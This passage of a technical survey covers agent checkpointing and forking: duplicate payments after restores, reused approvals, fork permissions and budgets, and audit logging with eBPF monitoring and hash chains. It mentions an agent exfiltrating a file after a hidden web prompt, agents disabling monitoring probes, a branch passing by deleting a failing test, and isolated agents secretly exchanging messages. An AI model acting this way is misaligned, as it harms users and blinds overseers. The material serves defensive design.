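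The rule depends only on the text of the command. A script called `check.sh` might change nothing, but its name doesn't show this, so DeltaBox makes a full save. Dong and colleagues describe Crab, another system from 2026, as using eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel, to decide how much each checkpoint needs to include. Monitoring what a command does could, in principle, avoid the save after `check.sh` and still catch a command that changes files unexpectedly. Dong and colleagues consider the approaches complementary, since Crab could choose what to save and DeltaBox could save it quickly.

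### Speed tests and security tests

The two papers with measurements report how fast copying is and whether the copies work. Neither reports an attack on the boundary between copies or a check for repeated random numbers.

| | DeltaBox | TimeTravelContainer |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Saves, restores and mass copying | Copying, memory use and repeated tool calls |
| Correct operation | 61 checks of the filesystem, all passed | Copies edited designs independently; KLayout results matched those of the conventional method |
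| Resistance to attack | Not tested | Not tested |

DeltaBox is fast partly because its branches share one virtual machine, with a weaker boundary between them. E2B took 424.7 milliseconds to restore a machine, and 61% of that time was spent waiting for the agent inside to respond after the virtual machine resumed. DeltaBox avoids this wait because its virtual machine never stops. But a malicious program that took over the kernel in one branch could reach every other branch in the machine. That may be acceptable when the branches are attempts at the same task, but different users' work should run in different machines. DeltaBox keeps the outer Firecracker boundary and doesn't change the host's kernel.

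When DeltaBox forks a process, the virtual machine keeps running, so its generation ID should not change. Programs that get random numbers from the kernel still receive different ones in each branch, because all the branches draw from the same running generator. If a program keeps its own random state, the fork duplicates it, as cloning a Firecracker VM does, but the program gets no new generation ID or VMClock value from which to detect the duplication.

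Some libraries try to detect forks themselves. Mbed TLS's *Random generator state cloning* warns that the library's versions up to 3.6.5, and version 4.0.0, don't protect one of its random generators when a process forks. Even with protection, the library can miss a copy that has the same process ID as the original. CRIU saves process IDs, so the library might not detect a process restored from disk, or one in a container that TimeTravelContainer has duplicated.

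An operator can test whether copies share random state before giving them any keys. The operator starts two copies from one snapshot, has every program that generates keys or tokens produce a few values in each, and compares the results. If any values match, the copies share random state. The copies may still be unsafe if the values differ, because a program may mix in the time or its process ID, which an attacker could guess.

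## Restoring and forking an agent: repeated actions, permissions and budgets

A restored agent has no record of the payments it made, the messages it sent or the approvals it used up after the snapshot, even if the operator gives its machine fresh random numbers and new keys. It may therefore repeat these actions, and if the snapshot is forked, each copy could repeat them.

### A payment sent just before a crash

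*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose user has asked it to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes up a unique reference for the transfer, and the bank pays. The agent then contacts another service, which returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent. The agent's framework automatically restores a checkpoint, or saved state, from before the transfer. That state includes the user's request but not the payment, so the agent sends Bob another $500 under a new reference. The bank's records show two ordinary transfers. The crash might be an accident, but Bob could have caused it if he controls the service that failed.

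Banks and payment companies expect some repeated requests, because a caller whose connection drops can't tell whether the payment went through. To prevent a double payment, the caller usually attaches a unique reference to the request and reuses it when retrying. The server then pays once and answers the repeated request with the original result.

This works for an ordinary program that has saved the reference or always calculates the same one, but a language model writes the request again from scratch. It may make up a different reference, as in the example, or describe the payment differently. Even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the model always choose the most likely next word, small rounding differences in graphics processors can change the text. When the text changes, a check for identical requests finds no match.

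The harness could prevent this duplicate payment by choosing the reference itself, saving it before the checkpoint and including it in every attempt. The reference has to stay the same across all attempts at the payment the user asked for. A program in the sandbox that draws a random reference after the restore will probably get a new one, especially if the operator has reseeded the machine as Firecracker advises.

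### The output commit problem

Zheng and colleagues trace the double payment to the output commit problem, which researchers on crash recovery have studied since the 1980s. A restore can't take back what a system has already sent, so before sending anything, the system should save enough information to ensure that no later recovery returns it to a state in which the output appears unsent.

For an ordinary program, saving the inputs is often enough to recover from a crash. The system restores an old checkpoint and supplies the same inputs, and the program produces the same payment with the same reference. An agent's harness would also have to save every answer from the model and reuse them instead of calling the model again. This works for crash recovery, when the agent should continue as before, but not for a deliberate restore, when the user usually wants the model to do something different.

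Even a careful record can be missing the bank's reply, because the bank and the record are separate systems. The agent can crash after the bank receives the request but before the harness saves the reply. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime (the software that runs agents and carries out their requests) that records what it is about to do before it contacts an outside service.

| Record found after the crash | Possible situation | Agent libOS's response |
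|---|---|---|
| No planned payment | Nothing went out | Nothing to recover |
| A planned payment, with proof that sending hadn't begun | Nothing went out | Cancels the plan and releases the permission and budget set aside for it |
| A payment that the runtime may have sent, with no result | The bank may or may not have paid | Marks the outcome as unknown and doesn't send it again |
| A payment with a result | The bank has answered | Keeps the result |

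Agent libOS doesn't treat a timeout or a missing reply as evidence that the bank didn't pay. If the bank lets callers look up a payment, and the developer has connected that lookup to the runtime, the runtime can find out whether the payment went through. Otherwise a person has to check. A job may therefore wait hours for someone to check a payment that never happened, but for most payments that is better than paying twice.

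Zhang tested crashes at six points in this sequence, and all six passed a check that included sending each request at most once. This protection only stops the runtime from resending an old request by itself. If someone restores the agent and the model writes a new request for the same payment, the runtime may be unable to detect the repeat. Zhang doesn't claim that the system makes every outside action happen exactly once.

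### What the ACRFence experiments found

Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Qwen3-32B as its model. They gave it simulated services: a bank that recognised repeated references, a cloud company that created servers, and a service that issued approvals. They placed each checkpoint after the agent had checked a task's details and before it took the irreversible step.

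All ten trials with a restore produced a duplicate action, compared with none of the ten trials without one, so the model didn't normally repeat actions. The paper doesn't separately report how often the agent's requests changed. But the simulated bank would have detected a repeated reference, so any duplicate transfer must have had a new one.

Ten duplicates in ten independent trials would be unlikely if the true duplication rate were below about 74%. That estimate applies only to one harness, one model and a few simulated tasks. An agent that looked up recent payments before sending money might produce far fewer duplicates.

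The paper calls these duplicates "Action Replay" and describes another failure, "Authority Resurrection". Suppose a manager gives an agent one-time approval to delete Alice's data, and the agent uses it. After a restore, the approval is back in the agent's state with no record that it was used. If an employee then tells the agent to delete Bob's data, the agent can present the same approval.

In the experiments, a server that checked only the approval's signature accepted the reused approval in both attempts. A server that kept a list of used approvals rejected every reuse. Two attempts is a small sample, but it is more informative here than it would be for the payments, because the outcome depends mainly on the server's check. Tying the approval to Alice's account would also have protected Bob.

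The list of used approvals has to be stored where a restore can't change it. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored Vault's database from a snapshot. The restore had rolled back the server's own record of what had been used.

Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured a tool call took effect exactly once. They collected reports of repeated actions, including LangGraph rerunning tools on resuming, CrewAI resending emails, and n8n charging customers again after a retry. The reports show that developers encounter duplicate actions outside the laboratory, but most are individual users' bug reports, so they can't show how common the problem is. Some describe repeated calls with no restore involved.

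### Telling a repeat from a new decision

After a restore, the agent may repeat the payment to Bob by mistake, or the user may have restored it to pay someone else. ACRFence, a proposed defence, would block the repeat but allow the new payment. It would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call, including the tool, its arguments and the branch of work the call came from. After a restore, a small language model, the analyser, would compare each new call with the log.

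If the new call is for $500 to Bob with a different reference, the analyser should treat the reference as incidental and recognise the payment as the same one. ACRFence then returns the bank's earlier response without contacting the bank. If the call is for $500 to Carol, ACRFence blocks it, shows the record of the earlier payment, and requires an explicit fork, a new branch with its own ID. If the call relies on an approval the agent has already used, ACRFence tells the agent so before the call goes out.

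An analyser of this kind saves developers from listing which fields matter for every tool, but it has to infer intentions that the call may not reveal. Suppose Bob has sent two invoices for $500, and the user restores the agent so that it can pay the second. The analyser could mistake this for a repeat and return the old receipt, and the agent would then report success while the second invoice went unpaid. If the restored agent instead split the original payment into two transfers of $250, the analyser might class them as new. ACRFence would still block them until someone declared a fork, but the paper doesn't specify who may do so, and if the agent can, the block would only delay the transfers.

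Zheng and colleagues tested the failures but haven't built ACRFence, so the analyser's accuracy is unknown. They acknowledge that it could misclassify calls and that attackers could try to deceive it. The log also has the gap described above, since a crash could happen after the bank pays but before ACRFence records the payment.

*Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a related approach in Crab, the system that decides how much each checkpoint needs to include. Crab gives a restored agent the saved responses for completed actions so that it doesn't repeat them. For payments, it would be sensible to combine such a defence with a reference chosen by the harness and a spending limit at the payment service, because neither depends on a model's judgement.

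### When parts of an agent return to different moments

A restore can also cause harm without repeating an action. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that removes malware from a repository, scans the cleaned files and records that they passed. Someone then restores the files from before the cleaning but keeps the agent's later state. The malware is back, and the agent may release it because its record still shows that the repository passed.

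Restoring a checkpoint returns everything it covers to an earlier state. Other parts of the system may keep their current state or restart, and the restore doesn't undo changes in the outside world. Wu and colleagues consider the result safe only if everything the agent relies on could have been true together in one uninterrupted run, a requirement they call "execution continuity".

Products differ in what they restore. LangGraph restores the workflow's messages and intermediate results, then runs all later steps again, including calls to models and tools. CrewAI also restores the workflow's state but skips tasks that the checkpoint lists as complete. Hermes, a general-purpose agent, restores project files and removes the latest turn of the conversation. Cline, a coding agent, lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. Restoring only the files is useful when the agent has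 understood a problem but edited the files badly. However, restoring one without the other can leave a history that doesn't match the files.

Wu and colleagues identify five kinds of failure, which could look like this in the repair job:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | The conversation mentions a running test server, but the checkpoint didn't save it |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | The saved conversation is a few minutes newer than the saved files |
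| Mismatch with outside state | The agent plans to push to a branch that a colleague has since deleted |
| Different decisions on replay | The developer approved one edit, but the restored agent writes another and applies it under the same approval |
| Unrecorded outside effect | The agent opens a second pull request because its state doesn't include the first |

The team demonstrated three attacks in which agents accepted malware as verified, forwarded mail without authorisation and paid twice. They also analysed 347 recorded tasks on each of five systems, 1,735 combinations in all, and confirmed suspected failures with actual restores. Failures were common, but their pattern depended on what each system saved. E2B's snapshots cover more than Cline's because they include running programs, but they can't restore the branch the colleague deleted.

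### Calculating whether an edit is safe

*When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the analyser's judgement with a calculation. Its lead author also led the ACRFence work. The paper treats checkpointing, forking, restoring and merging as "execution edits". In its main example, an agent is buying one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval, and authorises payment to supplier R. It then restores the checkpoint to compare supplier L, and asks to merge that branch into its current work. The restored files contain no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask for approval again or pay L as well.

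In the paper's model, a trusted runtime checks every outside action and keeps a record that the agent can't change. The record has four parts:

1. The workflow, which lists the possible actions, their order and the results that count as finishing. The school may buy from L or R, and payment must come before shipment.
2. The calls that refer to the same action. The approval before the restore and the one after it are a single action, while payments to L and R are two.
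3. The actions the runtime has already authorised and the progress of each call.
4. The version of the rules in force, which determines how the runtime treats a call that overlaps with an edit.

Zheng and colleagues prove that an exact checker needs all four parts. If one is missing, there are always two situations that look identical to the checker but need opposite answers.

When the restored agent requests the approval again, the runtime links the request to the existing approval and doesn't ask the school a second time. A payment to L would be a new action, and the runtime can't allow it after authorising payment to R because the school's policy allows payment to only one supplier.

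An edit is safe if the runtime can permit at least one set of action sequences that meets these conditions:

- Every step obeys the policy, counting the actions the runtime has already authorised.
- From every point the agent can reach, there is a permitted way to finish.
- If a required result is still possible at some point, there is a permitted way to reach it from there.
- The edit doesn't drop a required result unless the record shows that it is complete or the authority that required it has signed its removal.

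The third condition can rule out a combination of two plans that are each safe. Suppose a software team gets approval before deploying a normal release, but deploys an emergency release first and reports it afterwards. The policy forbids deploying first and getting approval afterwards. An agent proposes a workflow that keeps both kinds of release available.

1. The checker lists the complete sequences that the policy allows, which are "approve, deploy" and "deploy, report".
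2. It examines "deploy, report". After the deployment, the workflow still treats a normal release as possible, but that release could finish only with a late approval. The checker removes this sequence.
3. The emergency release now has no permitted way to finish, even from the start. The checker therefore removes "approve, deploy" too, because allowing it alone would abandon a required result.
4. No sequences remain, so the checker rejects the workflow and returns the list of removals as proof.

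The team could solve this by adding a first step in which someone declares the release type, so that the deployment no longer leaves the other release open.

If some sequences survive, together they form the largest safe set, so the checker doesn't forbid anything unnecessarily. The runtime turns this set into rules and applies them all at once. If the agent makes an outside call while the checker is working, the result is out of date and the runtime has to check again.

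Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, confirmed the central results for a finite version of the model. The proof that all four parts are necessary was done by hand. The software passed 19 tests written for the paper, and checking an acceptable edit took between 0.11 and 53.47 milliseconds for workflows with 2 to 128 possible results. The time can rise quickly when actions may happen in any order. Listing the 720 possible orders of six independent actions took about 50 milliseconds, but ten actions have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

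The guarantee also depends on assumptions that many agents don't meet. Every outside action has to go through the runtime, but an agent with open Internet access could bypass it. Someone has to register the workflow in advance, and the outside service has to recognise repeated requests or let the runtime look up their results. The checker rejects workflows that could repeat an outside action without limit, such as sending reminders until a customer replies. A team could instead register a workflow that sends up to five reminders.

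None of the tests used a live agent. The method seems best suited to purchasing, refunds and other work with a known procedure. In the repair job, it might cover the developer's approval and the pull request, and leave the agent free to edit and test files inside the sandbox.

### Which permissions a fork keeps

A checkpoint may list permissions that the agent has since lost. Agent libOS handles this by keeping permissions in the runtime, where each grant specifies a resource and what the agent may do with it. A grant can also have an expiry time or a limited number of uses.

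When someone forks an agent from a checkpoint, Zhang's runtime gives the fork only the saved grants that the original agent still has. It also removes every grant with a limited number of uses, even if some uses remain. For example, if the developer in the repair job forks Monday's 4 p.m. checkpoint at 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the fork does not get any saved grant that the original agent has lost by then.

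| Permission | In the checkpoint | The original agent on Tuesday | The fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the customer database | Yes | No, revoked on Monday evening | No |
| Download new packages | No | Yes, granted on Tuesday | No |
| Deploy once | Yes | Yes, still unused | No |

The fork can't regain the database permission because the checkpoint only sets an upper limit on what the fork may have. The current list can reduce that limit further, and a revocation always overrides the saved state. If the system simply reloaded the checkpoint, the permission saved on Monday would work again on Tuesday.

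Removing the one-time deployment approval prevents three forks from each using it. A fork that needs to deploy has to ask again. The runtime also discards any action the model had requested that was still waiting when the checkpoint was made, so the forks don't all carry it out.

These rules apply only to actions that go through the runtime, so removing a grant doesn't cancel a database key that a fork has inherited in its memory.

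Zhang tested the system with 33 scripted tasks. In the full version, none of the 119 recorded effects was unauthorised. With the limits on forks turned off, one of 120 was unauthorised, and one task failed its safety check. The limits therefore blocked a failure the tests were designed to include, but the tests don't measure how often a real agent would misuse inherited permissions.

### Three forks with $6 left

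Suppose an agent with a $10 cap has spent $4. It then creates three forks and does no more work itself. How much the forks can spend depends on how the harness handles the remaining $6.

| Rule | Limit for each fork | Further spending by all three | Total for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the remainder | $6 | $18 | $22 |
| Divide the remainder | $2 | $6 | $10 |
| Share one remainder | $6, less what the others spend | $6 | $10 |

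These figures exclude any overshoot from requests already in progress. In general, if the cap is B, the agent has already spent s and there are n forks, copying the remaining budget to each fork allows total spending of s + n(B − s). The other two rules limit the total to B.

Copying the budget to each fork is an easy mistake to make, because each fork's own record looks correct, with a $10 cap, $4 spent and $6 remaining. If three forks each immediately made three more, the nine new agents could spend $54 in total. E2B can start 100 copies in one call, and together they could spend $600.

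Restoring an older checkpoint can make this worse if the saved state includes the spending count. If the agent had spent only $1 when it saved the checkpoint, each fork would appear to have $9 left, and the three forks could spend $27 on top of the $4 already spent. The count, like the list of used approvals, should therefore be stored where a restore won't overwrite it.

Agent libOS avoids the copying mistake by reserving a fork's budget from the current parent. The runtime counts model calls, tokens, data and time, but not money, so the dollar amounts here are only illustrative. If the parent had $6 and the checkpoint carried a budget of $2, three forks would reserve all $6 and the runtime would refuse a fourth. If the checkpoint carried $6, the first fork would reserve everything. Whatever an agent uses also counts against every agent above it, so forks of forks can't exceed the top agent's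 limit.

Dividing the remaining budget equally can waste money, because one fork may stop at $2 just before finishing while another fails after spending 50 cents. Letting the forks share it avoids this, but one fork stuck in a loop can use up the others' money. A developer could give each fork $1 at first and keep $3 back for the one that makes the most progress. The original agent also needs some money that the forks haven't reserved, so that it can compare their results.

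### Adopting one branch

In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, branches work separately until the system adopts one of them and discards the rest. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, propose this arrangement for agents that try several solutions at once. In the repair job, three branches could start from the same repository:

1. The original files become read-only, and each branch gets its own view of them.
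2. Each branch edits files and runs tests without seeing the others' changes.
3. The first branch to pass its tests commits, which applies all its changes to the original in one step.
4. The other branches become invalid, because they started from files that have now changed.

A branch can also abort without affecting the others, and it can create its own branches, which commit to it rather than directly to the original. Because the original can't change while the branches are working, and only one branch can commit, nobody has to merge conflicting edits. But any useful changes in the other branches are lost.

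Wang and Zheng have built BranchFS, the part that handles files. It copies a file only when a branch first changes it. In preliminary tests, creating a branch took less than 350 microseconds regardless of repository size, and committing a small change took less than a millisecond. They have only proposed the other part, a Linux system call named `branch()` that would reliably stop every process in the losing branches. Until it exists, the harness has to stop those processes itself.

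Stopping the other branches as soon as one succeeds saves money. If three branches have $2 each and one succeeds when each has spent 80 cents, the job costs another $2.40 instead of as much as $6. But the first branch to pass may not have the best repair, and it might have passed only by deleting the failing test. The library that comes with BranchFS also lets developers run all the branches and commit the one with the highest score. That costs more, and the choice depends on how well the scores measure the quality of the repairs.

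Discarding a branch removes its file changes but not its outside effects. If two branches compared laptop suppliers for the school by placing orders, both could pay before either committed. The exact checker of Zheng and colleagues prevents this by choosing the branch that takes the first outside action and blocking outside actions in the other. But if the workflow lists asking a supplier for a quote as an outside action, even that minor step could settle the choice too early.

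Another option is to hold outside actions until the system has chosen a branch. Zheng and colleagues say a system called Atomix does this. In the repair job, each branch could prepare a pull request, and only the chosen branch would open one. This doesn't work if a branch needs the result of an outside action to continue, for example if it has to buy a software licence before it can run the tests. In that case, the agent should buy the licence once, before the fork, so that every branch starts from a state that includes the purchase.

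## What session records show and what they miss

If a discarded branch opens a pull request, an investigator will want to know which branch did it and who allowed it. A single log rarely contains the whole answer. The harness logs the command the model requested, the operating system can log what the command did on the machine, and the outside service logs the request it received. The investigator has to join the three logs, but the identifiers needed to match their entries often weren't saved.

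### One command in three logs

Suppose the agent in the repair job runs a script called `./submit.sh` at 9:41 on Tuesday morning. The script runs the tests, pushes the branch and opens a pull request. It also loads a tampered package, which opens a file of customer records and sends it to an outside address.

| Log | What it contains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tool call's ID, the command, the time, and the output "Tests passed, pull request 212 opened" | Anything the script did without printing it |
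| Operating system | The programs the script started, the files they opened, including `customers.csv`, and the addresses they contacted | The developer's request and approval, and usually the content of encrypted traffic |
| Code host | A push and pull request 212 from the account `repair-bot`, with a time and a request ID | The session, the command and anything sent to other sites |

The session records of Claude and OpenAI belong in the first row, so the colleague who reads one on Friday would see a successful repair. Only the operating system's log contains evidence of the theft. It shows that a program opened the file and then contacted an unknown address, but not whether the program sent the file's contents there.

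### Identifiers that join the logs

The operating system identifies the script by a process ID, a number it assigns when a program starts. It doesn't have the harness's call ID, but it does record which process started which.

| Logs to join | Possible identifier | How the join can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and operating system | Process ID and start time | The harness didn't save the process ID |
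| Operating system and code host | Time and network address | Many sandboxes share one outgoing address |
| Harness and code host | Pull request number or request ID | The script didn't print it |

An operating system reuses process IDs, so an investigator also needs the start time to identify a process. Machines that start from one memory snapshot begin with the same process IDs and the same `boot_id`. To tell their logs apart, the investigator needs the sandbox ID that the provider assigned to each copy. The three logs may also record different times for the same event, especially if a restored machine's clock still shows Monday afternoon.

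A proxy that adds credentials outside the sandbox is a good place to link session records to a service's logs, because it can record which sandbox sent each request alongside the request ID that the service returned. Giving each session its own account at the code host also helps, because the name `repair-bot` doesn't identify a session if 50 sessions use it. However, the company then has more accounts to create and close.

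### OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents

A company that runs agents from several makers may find the session ID under a different name in each maker's logs. OpenTelemetry, a monitoring standard, is developing common names for these fields.

An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans. A span is a timed record of one operation, with its own ID and usually the ID of the span above it. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, a 2026 walkthrough, shows an `invoke_agent` span at the top, with a `chat` span below it for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. For the script, the spans might be:

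1. `invoke_agent`, from 9:40:50 to 9:41:50, covers the agent's whole turn.
2. `chat` covers the model call that proposed the command.
3. `execute_tool`, from 9:41:03 to 9:41:40, covers the script.
4. `chat` covers the model call that read the output.

By default, this telemetry leaves out prompts and tool arguments because they can contain sensitive data. The third span would show that a tool ran for 37 seconds, but not that the command was `./submit.sh`. To see the command, an operator has to turn on content capture, which also copies any personal data in the conversation to the monitoring system.

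OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, in a copy from April 2026, lists these fields among others:

| Field | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | The type of operation, such as `invoke_agent` | Always |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | The agent | If applicable |
| `gen_ai.agent.version` | The agent's version | When available |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | The session or thread | When available |
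| `gen_ai.input.messages` and `gen_ai.output.messages` | Text sent to and from the model | No; the operator has to opt in |

A trace can follow these rules and still have no session ID. If an application manages its own conversation history, its developers "may" add the ID but don't have to. The list has no field for the person who approved an action.

The conventions also still have "Development" status, so names can change. They have moved to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, and TrueFoundry, a company that sells AI infrastructure, found no official release there as of 21 August 2026. In a later version of the agent page, OpenTelemetry split `invoke_agent` into one span for remote agents and another for agents in the same process, and added a span for workflows. Tools built for version 1.36.0 or earlier keep their old field names unless the operator opts in to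 the new ones. A company that stores traces for years should therefore record with them which version of the conventions they use.

Operators often keep only a sample of their traces to save money. A sample is enough for finding slow model calls, but an audit trail must include every action, because sampling could drop the command an investigator needs to see.

### AgentSight: watching an agent from the operating system

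Even with content capture on, the trace wouldn't show the tampered package, because the package never calls the model and prints nothing. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records an agent's conversation alongside its effects on the machine. It uses eBPF monitoring programs in the Linux kernel, so developers don't have to change the agent.

1. Probes on the functions of an encryption library copy the agent's messages to the model before encryption and the model's answers after decryption.
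2. Other probes record when a process starts, opens a file or connects to the network. A filter in the kernel drops events from processes that don't belong to the agent or descend from it.
3. AgentSight links the two streams with three clues. It looks at which process started which, at events within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model's answer, and at text that appears in both, such as a file name.
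4. A second language model reads the combined record and writes an assessment with a confidence score.

In the example, the text `./submit.sh` would link the model's answer to the script, and the chain of processes would link the script to the program that opened `customers.csv`, even if the program opened the file 30 seconds later, after the time window had closed. But if an attacker had planted a Git hook on Monday, AgentSight would link the hook only to the commit that ran it on Tuesday, and an investigator would have to search Monday's events for its origin.

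The team measured the slowdown with Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without it.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 seconds | 132.33 seconds | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 seconds | 23.64 seconds | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 seconds | 92.72 seconds | 0.4% |

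The paper claims an overhead below 3%, which is true of the 2.9% average but not of the first two tasks. With only three runs per task, some of the differences may also be due to chance, since a model's response time can easily vary by a second. Still, this kind of recording seems to add little enough running time for ordinary use. The figures don't include the cost of the second model.

In the first of AgentSight's three case studies, an agent had to build a C project whose instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent followed the prompt and sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. In the second case, AgentSight found an agent repeating a web search with the same incorrect arguments. In the third, six coding agents sometimes delayed each other by locking files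 the others needed.

These cases show that the combined record can contain enough to explain an incident. Zheng and colleagues report no error rates, so it's unclear how often the second model would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. The second model reads text that an attacker may have written, so the attacker could try to mislead it too.

AgentSight works best when the harness and the commands run on the same machine. With Claude Managed Agents, the calls to the model happen at Anthropic, so probes in the customer's sandbox would record only the commands' effects. The customer would have to combine those records with Anthropic's event log.

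The type of sandbox also affects what the probes can record. gVisor handles most system calls itself, so probes in the host's kernel would miss much of what a process does. In a microVM, the probes have to run in the guest's kernel, where an agent with root privileges might be able to disable them. The paper calls its observation points "tamper-proof", which is too strong for such a sandbox. An operator can at least send events off the machine as they occur, so an agent that stops the recording can't erase the events already sent.

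### Detecting changes to a record

Someone with access to the stored logs could still edit them afterwards. Hash chaining makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short number calculated from data, and a good hash function makes it impractical to find different data with the same hash. In a chain, the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash, and H is the hash function. In a small example, each entry is a number, the starting hash is 0, and each new hash is 5 times the previous hash plus the entry, modulo 101. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256 because anyone could forge entries with this one.

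| Situation | Entries | Hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Original log | 12, 30, 7 | 12, 90, 53 |
| Someone later changes 30 to 31 | 12, 31, 7 | 12, 91, 58 |
| The recorder never received the 30 | 12, 7 | 12, 67 |

An auditor who saved the original final hash, 53, can tell that the second log has changed, because its entries now produce 58. The auditor has to keep that hash somewhere the editor can't reach, or the editor can recalculate the whole chain and replace 53 with 58. Entries added since the auditor last saved a hash aren't protected, so a busy system should send its latest hash to a separate account every minute or so.

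Write-once storage prevents entries from being changed or deleted until a set date. If someone presents an edited copy, an investigator can compare it with the stored original. This protection depends on the storage company's controls and on who can change the retention settings.

Neither method can reveal the omission in the third row, because the chain is valid from start to finish and nobody has a saved hash that contradicts it. The harness may have crashed before it recorded the command, or the agent may have run the command in a way that the harness couldn't detect. Both methods will also preserve false entries along with true ones.

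Other evidence can reveal some gaps. If the harness numbers its events before sending them, a jump from 40 to 42 shows that one went missing. A recorder can also send a message every minute, even when it has nothing to report, so that a missing message reveals a gap. In November 2026, OpenTelemetry pointed out that an empty dashboard can mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. OpenAI similarly warns that a missing token count doesn't mean zero usage, and that recorded counts can change later.

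Comparing the three logs is a stronger check. If the code host lists a pull request but the harness's log has no command that created it, either the harness's log is incomplete or someone else used the account. The comparison won't reveal an action that is missing from all three logs.

Write-once storage can also conflict with a user's request to delete their data. A company can avoid this by storing only hashes there and keeping the entries somewhere it can delete them. Auditors can still check the rest of the chain after a deletion if each link uses the entry's hash instead of the entry itself. The company should mix a random value into each entry's hash and delete that value along with the entry. Otherwise, someone could hash a list of likely names and see which one matched.

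### Session A becomes B and C

A fork gives several sessions the same past. Suppose session A of the repair job ends with event 40, in which the developer approves one edit to the shared function. The harness takes a snapshot at 9:01 a.m. At 9:05, an operator starts session B from the snapshot and gives it the one-time approval. At 10:00, the security team revokes A's access to the customer database. At 11:00, the operator starts session C from the same snapshot, but without the approval.

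Suppose session A has logged 40 events when it is copied to create sessions B and C. The harness could copy A's history into both new logs. If B then adds 15 events and C adds 20, the three logs contain 40 + 55 + 60 = 155 entries, although only 75 events took place. If event 12 was the purchase of a $20 licence, a program that adds up spending across the logs will report $60. The harness could instead start B and C with empty logs that refer back to A. This avoids double counting, but if someone deletes A, B and C lose the events that explain what they were doing.

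In either case, "event 41" now exists in both B and C, so an event number identifies nothing without its session. A later reader also needs a record of how each copy began:

| Field | Session B | Session C |
|---|---|---|
| Parent session | A | A |
| Snapshot | `snap-7`, from 9:01 a.m. | `snap-7`, from 9:01 a.m. |
| Last shared event | 40 | 40 |
| Identity | Started by the developer; uses the account `repair-b` | Started by a scheduling program; uses the account `repair-c` |
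| Permissions at the start | Read the repository and customer database; edit the shared function once | Read the repository |
| Time of copying | Tuesday, 9:05 a.m. | Tuesday, 11:00 a.m. |

On Friday, the colleague finds that C edited the shared function at event 47 in its log. If the log includes the copied history, the developer's approval appears seven events earlier and seems to cover the edit. The permissions field shows that C never had that approval.

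The time of copying explains why C had no access to the database. A still had access when the snapshot was made, so a reader who knew only the snapshot's time might assume that C had access too. The snapshot and the last shared event need separate fields because saved files can be older than the saved conversation.

A hash chain can also cover the fork if the first new event in B and in C includes the hash of A's event 40. An auditor can then check that both continue from the same unaltered history, but still can't tell whether there is another copy, D. To make that possible, the service that makes the copies has to log every one, preferably where the copies can't change the log.

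The fields that OpenTelemetry listed for agent spans in April 2026 don't include the parent session or snapshot, so a team has to add fields for them. The team should also make sure that each copy of a machine gets a new conversation ID, since a harness that was running when the machine was copied may still have the old ID in memory and keep reporting it.

These fields record only the connections that an operator created, but agents can also affect each other through shared files or services. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). An investigator could piece this activity together only by reading across sessions.

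### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The high-risk category covers certain uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products regulated under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably qualify. An agent isn't high-risk merely because it is an agent or runs in a sandbox, so the repair job would normally fall outside the category.

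| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system or have it developed | Build in automatic logging |
| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs they control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers, who use the system in their work | Keep the logs they control for at least six months |

The EU has postponed these duties. Article 12 now takes effect on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

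Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. The period must suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly on personal data, can change it. A sandbox provider's default retention period may be much shorter. If a company's hiring agent relied on E2B's records of pauses and resumes as part of its required logs, the company would have to export them within seven days, E2B's default.

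Article 12 describes what the logs are for, including identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but mostly leaves their content to the provider. It lists required contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The Article doesn't mention parent sessions, snapshots or hash chains. But if a hiring agent forked while comparing applicants, its provider would find it hard to trace a rejection without knowing which copy made it and what that copy had inherited.
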